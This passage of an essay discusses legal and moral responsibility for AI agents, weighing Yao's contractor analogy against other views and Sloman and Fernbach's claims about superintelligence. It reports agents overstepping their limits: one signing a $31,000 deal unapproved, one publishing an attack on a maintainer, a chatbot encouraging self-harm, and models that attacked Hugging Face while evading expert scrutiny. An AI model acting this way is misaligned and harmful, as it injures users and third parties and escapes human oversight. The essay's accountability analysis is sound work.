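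- In a scenario based on lawsuits against the company Character Technologies, a companion chatbot drifts towards encouraging self-harm although its user never asked for anything of the kind. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons his duties for purposes of his own, which the law calls a frolic. The user would bear no responsibility, and the developer would be liable for a defective design.
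- A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and hadn't read the post. Yao would divide the blame according to how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and what safeguards the system had.

Yao proposes requiring developers to build agents that get confirmation before risky or irreversible actions, show how reliable their information is, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep secure records. Users would have less to watch for than under Sloman and Fernbach's implicit contract. The agent would have to wait for Heyneman's approval before committing him to $31,000, even if he was asleep.

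The contractor analogy is incomplete, however, because an agent, unlike a human contractor, has no money to pay for what it does wrong. Yao shifts the agent's share of liability to the company, which may well be fair, but contractor law alone doesn't require it. Courts haven't tested the framework, and Yao acknowledges that users may get into the habit of approving every request.

Yao's claim that the shared activity is an illusion has little support in the paper, which cites only a 2004 article for it, written long before language models. But the paper's proposals don't depend on that claim. Even if an agent could truly share Heyneman's goal, he wouldn't have agreed to the sponsorship, and a human assistant who signed such a deal overnight would also have exceeded her authority.

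Strasser fears that treating machines only as tools will leave nobody responsible for some harms, because a tool can't be responsible and the human has a good excuse. She and Wilby would instead divide moral responsibility between the human and the machine in limited cases. A user who can't predict a machine or react fast enough to stop it might deserve a smaller share. Yao agrees that users often deserve less blame but gives the rest to companies, which can compensate people and change their designs. For someone who has lost money or suffered harm, that is more useful than assigning some of the moral responsibility to the machine.

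### Could a machine that can't share goals outsmart people?

Sloman and Fernbach's reassurance about superintelligence depends on the claim that a machine cannot outsmart people unless it can share goals.

A language model learns about people mainly from text, and it can often infer what someone wants without ever having shared a goal with anyone. The idea that understanding goals depends on sharing them still has some appeal because of how children learn. If children come to understand minds partly by doing things with other people, a child who could never share a goal might grow up with a poor grasp of what others want. A language model may also miss things that a child would pick up in play.

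Outsmarting someone also requires much less than fully understanding her. A chess computer can beat a world champion without any information about why she took up the game. The low-ranking chimpanzee and the swindler get what they want by inferring someone else's goal, without sharing it.

Recent events also count against Sloman and Fernbach's view. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face weren't superintelligent, and OpenAI eventually discovered what they had done. By then, though, the models had got past people who knew a great deal about them.

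If machines can't share goals, we have more reason to worry. A partner who shares your goal has a reason not to cheat you, but a machine that can infer your goal without adopting it lacks that reason and can use what it knows against you.
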